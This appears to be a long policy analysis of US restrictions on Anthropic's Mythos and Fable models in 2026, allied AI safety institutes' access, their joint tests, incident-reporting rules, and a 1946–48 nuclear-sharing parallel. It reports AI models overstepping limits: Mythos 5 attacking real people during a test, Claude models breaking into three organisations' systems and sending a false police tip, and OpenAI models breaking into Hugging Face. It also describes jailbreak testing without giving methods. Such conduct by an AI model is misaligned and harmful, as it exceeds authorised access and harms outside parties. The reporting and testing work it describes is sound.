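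Developers may also be reluctant to give a regulator access to their models, as RUSI observed. A serious fault found by the AI Office could lead to a legal case, while UK AISI cannot fine anyone. Anthropic made its first EU offer to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. That fits RUSI's explanation, but a cybersecurity agency is also the obvious recipient for a model that is good at hacking. Anthropic was not avoiding the regulator altogether, since it had signed the EU's code of practice and was talking to the AI Office under it. If the AI Office hires strong testers and developers still withhold unreleased models from it, fear of regulation will look like the better explanation.

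On the present evidence, capacity and existing relationships probably mattered most in April, and US policy from June.

### Did alliance or testing skill predict access?

| Tester | Ties with the United States | Testing capacity | Access to Mythos models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | NATO ally and close intelligence partner; top tier for chips in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | Preview in April, Mythos 5 by July, Mythos 5.2 before release; not Mythos 5.1 before release |
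| EU AI Office | Most EU members are NATO allies; members split between two chip tiers | More than 125 staff, but hiring problems in 2025 | Did not answer when asked in April |
| ENISA | As for the AI Office | Cybersecurity agency, not mainly a model tester | Mythos 5 from September |
| Japan's institute | Treaty ally; top tier for chips | Smaller than UK AISI | Unclear |
| South Korea's institute | Treaty ally; top tier for chips | Smaller than UK AISI | Unclear |

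Britain had both close ties with Washington and the strongest testing institute, so its early access in April could have been due to either. Britain still had both in September, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it while giving the model to American organisations. METR, a private non-profit with no government backing, tested the model before release. Once Washington took an interest in who got access first, being American mattered more than being a close ally or a good tester.

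Britain's skill at testing models and its alliance with the United States may both have helped it recover its access. Few other governments could offer developers so much useful testing, and Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. Neither he nor the White House explained why the United States had changed its position.

In September, ENISA received Mythos 5, which UK AISI had been testing in July. Neither body had Mythos 5.1, so Britain was still about two months ahead. ENISA's access therefore does not show that skill and alliance mattered little, even though it came in the same month that Britain went without Mythos 5.1.

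Japan and South Korea could each have been among the few countries that evaluated Mythos Preview early, since Stanciuc named only the UK. Both have had safety institutes since 2024, and Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's in October 2025. Despite their alliances with the US, the June directive applied to both countries, and US officials suspected a South Korean telecommunications company of links to China.

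A better test would compare countries that have either testing skill or a close alliance with the United States, but not both. Singapore has an active institute but no US defence treaty, while Australia is a close ally with a much newer institute. If American developers regularly gave Singapore unreleased models and made Australia wait, that would suggest skill matters more than alliance.

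## Did the network of safety institutes suffer, and were the controls to blame?

The Network kept all ten members and kept working during the model restrictions of 2026, although the head of South Korea's institute said the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts. The restrictions cannot have caused the Network's most visible changes, a new name and a smaller American role in joint tests, because those changes came first. The restrictions also had little joint work to interrupt, since none of the Network's published tests is known to have used a model reserved for approved users.

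### Three joint tests, with less American involvement each time

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and the US institute became its first chair. Members agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods, the interpretation of results and information sharing, according to a 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

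American, British and Singaporean experts had just finished a trial run in which they gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and met weekly to compare their work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the Singaporeans first scored the model at 89.9% on school maths problems, while the Americans scored it at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the American score was about nine points above the British one. The Americans had spent more time refining their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step.

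Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next test, whose results came out during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether the safeguards of two open-weight models worked in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers also found that the AI model grading the answers made mistakes, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

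The United States played a small part this time. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, credits it with comments and analysis on a separate set of hacking tests, which Britain led. Vij and colleagues do not name the United States among the participants in the language tests, and neither does *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

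In July 2025 the Network published a test of AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better of the two models behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language. AI graders disagreed with human ones in roughly a quarter of cases. Britain led the hacking tests, where the models ran into software faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated what they could do.

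*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every Network member except the United States as a participant in this test. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but this is probably the number of Network members. The United States had not left the Network, however. Australia's Department of Industry lists it among the attendees at that month's Vancouver meeting, where members discussed the results. Kenya worked on the test but is not on the Australian list of attendees.

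| Date | Joint work | US role |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trial test and founding meeting | Co-led the test, hosted the meeting and took the chair |
| February 2025 | Tests of safeguards in ten languages and of hacking ability | Comments and analysis on the hacking tests |
| July 2025 | Test of agents; Vancouver meeting | Not listed in the test; attended the meeting |
| December 2025 | San Diego meeting | Hosted |
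| July 2026 | Seoul meeting | Not known |
| July 2026 | Guidance on automated testing | Member; its own draft guidance was a main source |

The country that set the tiers did less joint work. If the tiers had been driving countries away, those with the worst access should have been the ones to do less. Singapore and Kenya were both in the middle tier for chips during the first months of 2025, but Singapore helped lead all three tests and Kenya took on more. In the February test, Kenya checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the July test, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and helped analyse the hacking results. The chip limits never took effect, so this only shows that a low ranking by itself did not deter either country.

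The Network also had inequalities that had nothing to do with export rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African testing projects, classifies the language test as "extractive collaboration". Singapore led the exercise and built the annotation guide and scoring tools. Kenya supplied labour and language skills, but did not choose the models or define the measures, and had no documented right to repeat the test. A Kenyan official who felt like a junior partner in 2025 could have felt the same without any American controls.

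### How the Network lost the word "safety"

Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, and the American one did so in June. *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (Yoo, 2025) reports that both changes stirred speculation about the Network's direction. The article is one of a series of interviews that the regulatory news service MLex conducted with Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute.

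At Vancouver in July, members considered renaming the Network too, but some objected and the proposal failed. They agreed to keep working together despite their differences, and the UK was due to take over the leadership from the United States after November. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), which reports on the meeting, does not identify the objectors. By the San Diego meeting in December, the members had agreed on the new name. Kim attributed the change to the need to adjust priorities to rapid advances in AI, and *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) adds that the UK had led the calls for it.

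The American government, which had hosted the San Diego meeting, described its role in terms of national advantage. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Every government pursues its interests in such a group, but few say so as bluntly in an announcement of shared scientific principles. NIST also pointed out that many of the agreed principles reflected CAISI's work. So the United States had stepped back from the joint tests but kept considerable influence over the methods.

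### Unease in Seoul

The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference and within two weeks of the end of the US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports Kim's statement that the restrictions had caused unease among the leading institutes. Delegates had asked the US government to share relevant information earlier, before it took similar action again. Kim also described growing concern that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

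The delegates reportedly asked only for warning before an institute lost access to a model, not for a right to keep using it. Warning would have let the institute save its results or finish an urgent test. The request suggests that the delegates were worried mainly about American reliability. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper from August 2026, similarly argues that restriction by "unexplained administrative letter" maximises uncertainty, and that the June restrictions punished allies indiscriminately. The risk for Washington is that a user who knows a ban is coming could rush to extract what they can from the model first. That risk is small with a government institute that already tests the model under agreed terms.

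Kim's account is the most direct evidence that the restrictions damaged trust within the Network, but it comes from one official describing unnamed delegates. He also had a stake in the matter, because fear of losing American models strengthens the case for funding a Korean institute. But his institute had already won a sharp budget increase for 2026 by the previous October, when he told MLex that collaboration in the Network remained strong despite changes in US policy (Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Because he had played down earlier American changes, his account of alarm is more credible than a habitual critic's complaint would be.

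In its account of the Seoul meeting, UK AISI described members showing one another their testing tools and discussing the difficulties of testing agents, but did not mention the restrictions. This omission does not contradict Kim, because Britain had good reason not to publicize a dispute with Washington. It coordinates the Network and depends on American companies for early access to models.

### Guidance that did not need restricted models

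That same month, the Network completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It is a manual for outside testers on automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The manual turns the principles agreed at San Diego into practical steps, such as checking that a test measures what it is meant to, scoring every model the same way and looking through the records for faults. It also advises testers to try to get a model's best performance when they want to know the limit of its abilities, since poor instructions can hide what it can do. That advice follows from the 2024 trial run, in which different instructions changed a score by nine points.

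The manual drew most notably on NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance that CAISI had opened for public comment until 31 March. Delegates who were uneasy about Washington's conduct were therefore finishing a document based partly on an American text. This is some evidence that technical cooperation can outlast a political quarrel, but the timing weakens it. Members had settled the main principles by February, and UK AISI had promised fuller guidance later in the year, so much of the work was probably done by 12 June. Abandoning it would have wasted their effort without restoring access to a model.

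The guidance also covers the least sensitive part of the Network's work. It explains how to use existing tests, many of them public, but not how to build new ones. It also excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. A tester could follow nearly all of it with a model downloaded from the internet. Members could therefore agree on all of it without sharing secrets with each other, and without the United States letting any of them use Mythos 5.

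### Other quarrels, and what they can explain

The restrictions came after a year and a half of other disputes between Washington and its allies.

| Date | Source of strain | What it might explain in the Network |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A new US administration takes office | The smaller American role in joint tests |
| 11 February 2025 | The US and UK refuse to sign the Paris summit statement | Doubts about both governments' commitment |
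| February and June 2025 | The British and American institutes drop "safety" from their names | The Network's own change of name |
| From March 2025 | US tariffs on allies | General distrust of Washington |
| January 2026 | US tariff threats against European countries over Greenland | Distrust, mainly in Europe |
| February 2026 | The US does not endorse the second International AI Safety Report, and rejects global governance of AI at the India summit | Doubts about American support for shared work |
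| April to July 2026 | US restrictions on Mythos and Fable | The unease in Seoul and the request for warning |

The new name, the change of leadership and the smaller American role in the tests all came before the model restrictions of April 2026, so the restrictions cannot explain them. The chip tiers of early 2025 are not a convincing cause either. Britain, which pressed for the new name, was in the top tier, and the United States had no reason to leave a joint test because of limits it had placed on others. The change of administration explains the American retreat better. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024), published within days of the founding meeting, reported that observers already expected trouble before the new administration took office.

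The Network may also have slowed down before the restrictions. It published three joint tests in its first eight months, but UK AISI mentioned no fourth in its accounts of either the San Diego or the Seoul meeting. Some members may have preferred to turn what they had learned into guidance. Comparing the summer of 2026 with the Network's first year could therefore lead people to blame the June directive for a slowdown that may have begun months earlier.

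The Paris dispute had little visible effect on technical work. Britain refused to sign the summit statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, in the same week that the Network presented the language and hacking tests Britain had helped to lead. A year later, Britain was coordinating the Network and supporting the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks by experts from many countries. Its AI minister wrote a foreword praising international collaboration. A government could evidently refuse to sign a political statement without withdrawing from scientific work. The United States was similarly selective at the India summit, where it rejected global governance but joined the final declaration.

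Tariffs did not stop sensitive work either, at least in South Korea's case. In late January 2026, President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15% to 25%. The same week, from 26 to 29 January, about 30 people from the Korean institute met 11 American officials and researchers, including some from CAISI and two US national laboratories. They discussed how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and worked through case studies of attempts to get such help from models. Korean AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) describes the meeting as a follow-up to one in California the previous August.

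This history makes it more likely that the model restrictions caused the unease in Seoul. Kim had reported strong cooperation after months of tariffs, name changes and American policy shifts, and his staff had kept meeting American experts. He then named the Mythos restrictions as the source of the trouble, and the delegates asked for notice of the next model ban, which would not help with other disputes such as the one over Greenland. The earlier quarrels may still have made the shock worse, because an institute that already doubted Washington would find an unexplained ban more alarming. One interview is not enough to determine how much the restrictions and the earlier quarrels each contributed.

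No member is known to have acted on this unease by leaving the Network or refusing joint work, and cooperation between allies continued. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a cooperation agreement in July (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*). On 8 and 9 October, 30 researchers and engineers from Japan and South Korea held their institutes' first joint technical workshop (日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). These contacts might reflect ordinary growth among young institutes or an effort to depend less on Washington. Because no American body was involved in either, they do not show that the institutes trusted the United States as much as before.

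### Joint tests of restricted models

The restrictions most affected the testing of models that were not publicly available, which the Network had done least. The models in its tests were mostly ones that anyone could download. The July 2025 test also included closed models, whose names the Network withheld, but members could presumably use these as ordinary customers. Governments that tested a model together before its release did so in pairs. In 2024, the American and British institutes both examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) calls these "separate but complementary tests". Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 therefore harmed British testing directly without stopping any known Network project.

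The 2024 trial run shows how institutes can catch each other's errors when they test the same model. The Singaporean team discovered its mistake on the maths problems because two other teams had run the same test and scored higher. If only Singapore had had access to the model, its partners could have read its methods and perhaps questioned them, but they would have had no other score to compare, and the 89.9% result might have stood. From 26 to 30 June 2026, approved US agencies could use Mythos 5 while their British, Japanese and Canadian counterparts could not. Any American testing error in those days would have been harder for anyone abroad to catch.

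This problem is likely to grow as the Network turns to agents, the main subject it chose for further guidance after Seoul. Downloadable models are good enough to work out how to record an agent's actions or set up a safe test environment. But some of the most worrying behaviour, such as Mythos 5's attempted attack in July, has appeared first in restricted models. A member that cannot use such a model has to rely on what the institutes and companies with access choose to tell it.

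## Do allies still warn each other about AI incidents and flaws?

Since the June directive, British government testers have continued to publish the faults they find in American models. Much less is known about private warnings between governments. No published agreement requires allies to tell each other about AI incidents, and there is no public sign that the US government warned any ally about the flaw that led to the June shutdown before access ended.

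### Who has to tell whom

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, gives developers two days to make a first report of infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

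If an attacker used an American model to wreck part of Spain's power grid, the developer would have two days to tell the AI Office, which could inform other EU governments but would have to protect the company's trade secrets. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement, but does not require it to. The British and Japanese governments might well first hear about the attack from the news or from Spain's cyber agency.

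The clearest US duty to report AI incidents comes from California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office may pass reports to the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

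At the federal level, incident reporting depends mostly on company promises. When its models returned, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also said it would share its threat reports with government partners before publication and join a software-flaw clearinghouse created under the June executive order. These promises all appear in a passage about working with the US government.

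International bodies have mostly worked on common reporting formats. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mainly rich democracies, published a framework listing 29 pieces of information an incident report could contain, such as the harm done and the system involved. The framework does not require anyone to file a report. The G7's reporting process, which the OECD runs, asks developers to describe how they manage risks and publishes their answers. These answers help governments compare companies but would not alert them to a new incident.

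On 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, a British minister describing the country's international work on AI to the House of Lords mentioned bilateral programmes, the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and partnerships between institutes (Hansard, the official record, *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance*, 2026). Officials could use any of these to pass on a warning, but none exists mainly for that purpose.

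| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | Would another ally learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | EU members might; others only under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | State emergency office | Only if a US body chose to pass it on |
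| Anthropic's June promises | Anthropic, voluntarily | US agencies | Not promised |
| OECD framework | Nobody has to | Whoever adopts the format | Depends on who adopts it |
| G7 reporting process | Developers, voluntarily | The public | Yes, but it covers general practices |
| UK AISI's test findings | UK AISI, by its own practice | The developer, often followed by the public | Once published |

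The EU also has a rule that would require companies to report incidents involving high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to the country where the incident happened. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

### How the June flaw report travelled

The flaw behind the June directive probably fell outside the European and Californian duties, because nobody is known to have caused harm with it. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a concerning bypass leading to a harmful result. Under the EU code, developers should also update their safety report on a model if their case for its safety no longer holds, but Anthropic considered the finding minor.

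British testers had already found a way through Fable 5's safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads this work at UK AISI, wrote on 9 June that he and a colleague had got harmful answers from the model within hours of getting access, according to The Stack. After two more days, their method sometimes worked on multi-step tasks. He described this as "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, since Davies claimed only progress towards one.

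Davies made his finding public on launch day, but Washington is not known to have acted on it. It acted on a separate finding by Amazon. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon then called US officials to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but Herrera and Nolan wrote that the finding came up in a call about something else. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

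| Washington time | London time | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| By 9 June | By 9 June | UK AISI knows it can get past some safeguards; Davies announces this without giving the method |
| 11 June, evening | Night of 11–12 June | US officials hear of Amazon's finding |
| 12 June, 1 pm | 6 pm | Anthropic hears that it has 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | 10:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive |
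| 12 June, about 10 pm | 13 June, about 3 am | Users everywhere have lost access |
| 30 June | 30 June | Anthropic publishes its account of Amazon's report |

Even Anthropic learned little from the government. A source at the company told Axios that the caller at 1 pm mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. Anthropic says that the directive was no more specific and that officials described the evidence only verbally. The company had to work out which report had prompted the order.

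The secrecy came more from choices by Amazon and the US government than from any reporting rule. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often sought its advice on security risks and that it did not share details of those discussions. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of an American security company, who thought the US government had overreacted. Nobody has said that an allied government saw the report that week. If Anthropic had wanted to send it to London, its lawyers might first have asked whether an unpublished account of a failing safeguard needed an export licence.

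### Did Washington tell its allies first?

Washington probably did not warn allied governments before the shutdown, judging by what they did afterwards. On 14 June, the European Commission was still examining the practical consequences for European users, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost the model without warning, and that British officials lobbied the White House over the weekend after the shutdown. Delegates from several safety institutes later asked Washington to inform them earlier next time, which they would have had less reason to do if it had warned them.

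It is unclear whether the British government knew beforehand. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said the government was "in touch with the US Government" and watching closely. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records no statement from her about whether London had known. British intelligence works closely with the NSA, which had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release, so someone in London may have heard privately, but any such warning did not reach the hospitals.

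Allies could have used a warning about the flaw and another about the ban. A technical briefing on the flaw would have given a ministry in Tokyo little protection, because several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic later found. A few hours' notice of the ban would have been more useful, since the ministry could have moved urgent work to another model.

Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, told The Stack that the ban also kept UK AISI, while it lasted, from helping Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government. CAISI tested the new safeguard, but UK AISI could not check whether it also stopped the method UK AISI had found for getting past the old ones.

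### Does fear of a ban keep people quiet?

Simple arithmetic shows when fear of a ban would outweigh the benefit of reporting a flaw. Suppose an institute values its access to a model at 100, and thinks that reporting a flaw would raise the chance of losing access from 2% to 10%. The report then has an expected cost of 8. If the institute considered only its own interests, it would report the flaw only if it valued the repair at more than 8. (The numbers are invented.)

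An institute may readily report a very dangerous flaw, because its own country needs the repair. It will be more tempted to stay silent about a flaw that looks alarming but does little real harm, because a ban is quite likely and a repair is worth little. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding was of this kind.

A common severity scale could help people who find flaws predict how a government would react. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. But the developers would be writing the scale used to judge their own products, and it would reassure people who find flaws only if Washington used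 it too.

Nobody is known to have hidden a flaw because of the June directive, but the disclosures since then are better evidence.

UK AISI continued to report AI incidents and flaws publicly. In August it reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of the institute's own tests, even though this was embarrassing for the institute and could have given Washington a reason to restrict the model again. On 28 September, four days after news broke of the White House's "US first" request, it published unfavourable findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although waiting might have avoided trouble. These public reports cannot show whether British officials became more guarded in private.

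American companies also kept disclosing incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then searched its own test records. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It encouraged other laboratories to make similar searches. The report came a month after a government ban on two of Anthropic's models ended. These disclosures do not prove that companies report everything, since a victim such as Hugging Face might have gone public anyway.

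On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Part of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the tip, rather than from fear of a ban, so the French government might have waited just as long to hear about a false tip to the police in Lyon.

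The ban could also encourage some companies to report more. One person familiar with the events told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." A company that thinks this way might tell Washington about every flaw, but tell London and Brussels only what it had to. Rivals can also profit from a report that gets a competitor's model withdrawn. Amazon has less reason to do this because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios does not name the five or more other companies that called officials in June, so their motives are unknown.

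### How allies share software flaws

Allied governments have much more practice at warning each other about flaws in ordinary software than in AI. Cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand regularly publish joint warnings. For private warnings, security teams in many countries use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely the recipient may share a report. A report marked red is for the named recipients only, while one marked clear may go to anyone.

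Allies also use a common numbering system for security flaws. The CVE programme, which the US government funds and the American non-profit MITRE runs, gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number, so engineers in Warsaw and Washington can be sure they are discussing the same one. No such system is in general use for jailbreaks. Two institutes could therefore find the same jailbreak and not realise it unless they compared the details they most want to keep secret.

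In April 2025, Europe had reason to fear losing this system when MITRE warned that its US government contract would run out the next day. The American cyber agency CISA extended the contract at the last moment. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre promoted an alternative numbering system that would not depend on a single central body. In May, ENISA opened a European vulnerability database. The scare made the database look more urgent, but EU law had required it since 2022.

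Europe stayed in the American CVE programme while building a fallback. In November 2025, ENISA took on a larger role in the programme, overseeing some of the European organisations that assign CVE numbers. This closer cooperation suggests that hedging need not reduce the flow of warnings. The comparison with AI export controls is limited, because the contract problem affected American users as much as European ones, the contract was extended before anyone lost the service, and CVE records are public.

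The EU has gone further by requiring its members to warn one another about some product flaws. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give notice within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The national team that receives the notice must normally pass it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The AI Act's incident rules do not impose this duty on governments in the same way.

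Warnings between allies matter more for ordinary software than for hosted AI models. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, millions of users still have to install the fix, and each government has to get its own hospitals and ministries to do so. When Anthropic fixes a safeguard on its servers, every user gets the fix at once. A British tester can therefore protect people in Japan by telling only the developer. Anthropic points out that software flaws are easier to find and fix than jailbreaks, so some AI warnings would arrive without a complete fix.

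This reasoning fails once a model has attacked somebody. The victims may be in another country, and they need to know what the attacker accessed. Cyber agencies could warn them through the channels they already use for other break-ins. Britain already connects AI safety and cybersecurity work at home. In the Lords debate of 16 June, the minister said that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had worked together on advice to companies and regulators after the tests of Mythos.

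There is no public example of one allied government privately warning another about an AI incident, before or since June 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings have become rarer.

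## What happened after the US cut Britain off from nuclear research in 1946?

Britain helped invent the atomic bomb, lost access to most American nuclear research in 1946 and regained it only in 1958. The two governments resumed exchanges on health and reactor safety in 1948, but American officials were slow to release information even on those topics. This secrecy may have made Britain's Windscale reactor harder to design safely, and popular accounts link it to the fire there in 1957, but British engineers had known about the hazard for five years by then.

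### Promises that Congress had not seen

The wartime partnership had already broken down once before 1946. After the US Army took over the American bomb project, its security rules limited the exchange with Britain to little more than two technical subjects, according to Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943.

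Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes the terms of the wartime agreement. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project would exchange everything, while a joint committee would decide case by case what to share about large plants. Britain let the US president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war. Each country also promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that "full collaboration" should continue after the war unless both sides decided to end it.

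In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a note calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. Attlee expected help building plutonium reactors, while Truman said the words covered only basic science. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) reported that Attlee had asked Canada's prime minister to take a strong position on the phrase.

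Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The Act barred the US government from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The maximum penalty for passing on secrets was death. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that members of Congress first heard in May 1947 that Britain had a say over using the bomb, which outraged two leading senators. Congress had therefore passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

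Britain was already planning its own programme before the Act, so the Act was not the cause. In Arneson's chronology, Britain had announced that it would build plutonium reactors by the time the talks stalled in April 1946. The announcement made American officials less willing to share, because they feared that an enemy could easily reach reactors in Britain. Prestige and industry also motivated the programme, and Batten (2011) describes nuclear power as central to Britain's idea of its post-war future. In January 1947, British ministers secretly decided to make a bomb. Historians disagree about how much Parliament influenced atomic policy in these years. Margaret Gowing, Britain's official nuclear historian, thought Parliament had no real say, but Roitto's *Dissenting Visions* (2015) disputes this.

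### What the 1948 arrangement kept open

The United States returned to negotiations because it needed uranium. Half the ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain, which had little immediate use for it, while the American bomb plants were running short. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement. The United States would get all the Congo's ore for two years and could draw on Britain's stockpile. Britain also gave up its say over American use of the bomb. In return, the three countries would exchange information in nine areas.

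Four of the nine had a direct bearing on safety.

| Area | Use for safety | What happened in 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Protecting workers and the public from radiation | US commissioners cleared it for exchange in February |
| Basic properties of reactor materials | Covered fuel elements, coolants and moderators, the materials that slow neutrons | US commissioners cleared it in July, with one dissenting |
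| Design of natural-uranium power reactors | Comparing designs | American reactor experts visited Britain in May and June |
| Experience with certain low-power reactors | Learning from operation | US commissioners cleared heavy-water reactors in February |

The other five were research with isotopes, the properties of the elements, extraction chemistry, the detection of distant nuclear explosions, and subjects the three countries were ready to declassify.

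American officials expected to benefit from the exchange. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that it seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and that "We stand to learn more than we give." He was trying to win over sceptical legislators, but American scientists did want to know what the British and Canadians were doing.

Even health information was contentious. Lewis Strauss, one of the five US atomic energy commissioners, warned that an enemy could use it to prepare defences against radiological weapons. Another commissioner, Sumner Pike, thought its value to medicine and workers outweighed this risk. To satisfy Strauss, the commissioners decided to treat the nine areas only as general headings and require officials to get further approval for each topic within them.

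Read strictly, the wording on reactor design also excluded the reactors for which Britain most needed advice. It covered natural-uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted", according to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). The two reactors that Britain was building at Windscale to make plutonium wasted all the power they generated. Fans blew air through the core and up a chimney, and Nuclear Engineering International puts the heat lost at 100 megawatts per reactor.

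In practice the visiting Americans did discuss them. Walter Zinn, the head of the Argonne laboratory, asked why Britain was developing a gas-cooled reactor when the American plutonium reactors at Hanford already worked. The British physicist John Cockcroft gave him the technical reasons and confirmed that Britain wanted plutonium. Zinn was startled, and his report turned Strauss firmly against the exchange.

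### Why approved topics stayed closed

That summer a misjudged letter nearly ended the exchange. Cyril Smith, a British-born American metallurgist, was planning a trip to England, and an official at the US commission authorised him by letter to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" with British scientists. When Strauss saw the letter on 12 August, he feared that Smith would give away weapon secrets. Pike cabled across the Atlantic and found Smith the next day. Smith had not yet visited the British laboratory at Harwell, so he had revealed nothing. Hewlett and Duncan nevertheless judge that the affair left technical cooperation "almost in shambles".

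Nine days after Strauss saw the letter, David Lilienthal, the US commission's chairman, announced in New York that the United States, Britain and Canada were cooperating "in an expanded way", according to the Northern Advocate's *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets* (1948). Pike had already told Lilienthal that the exchange was in deep trouble.

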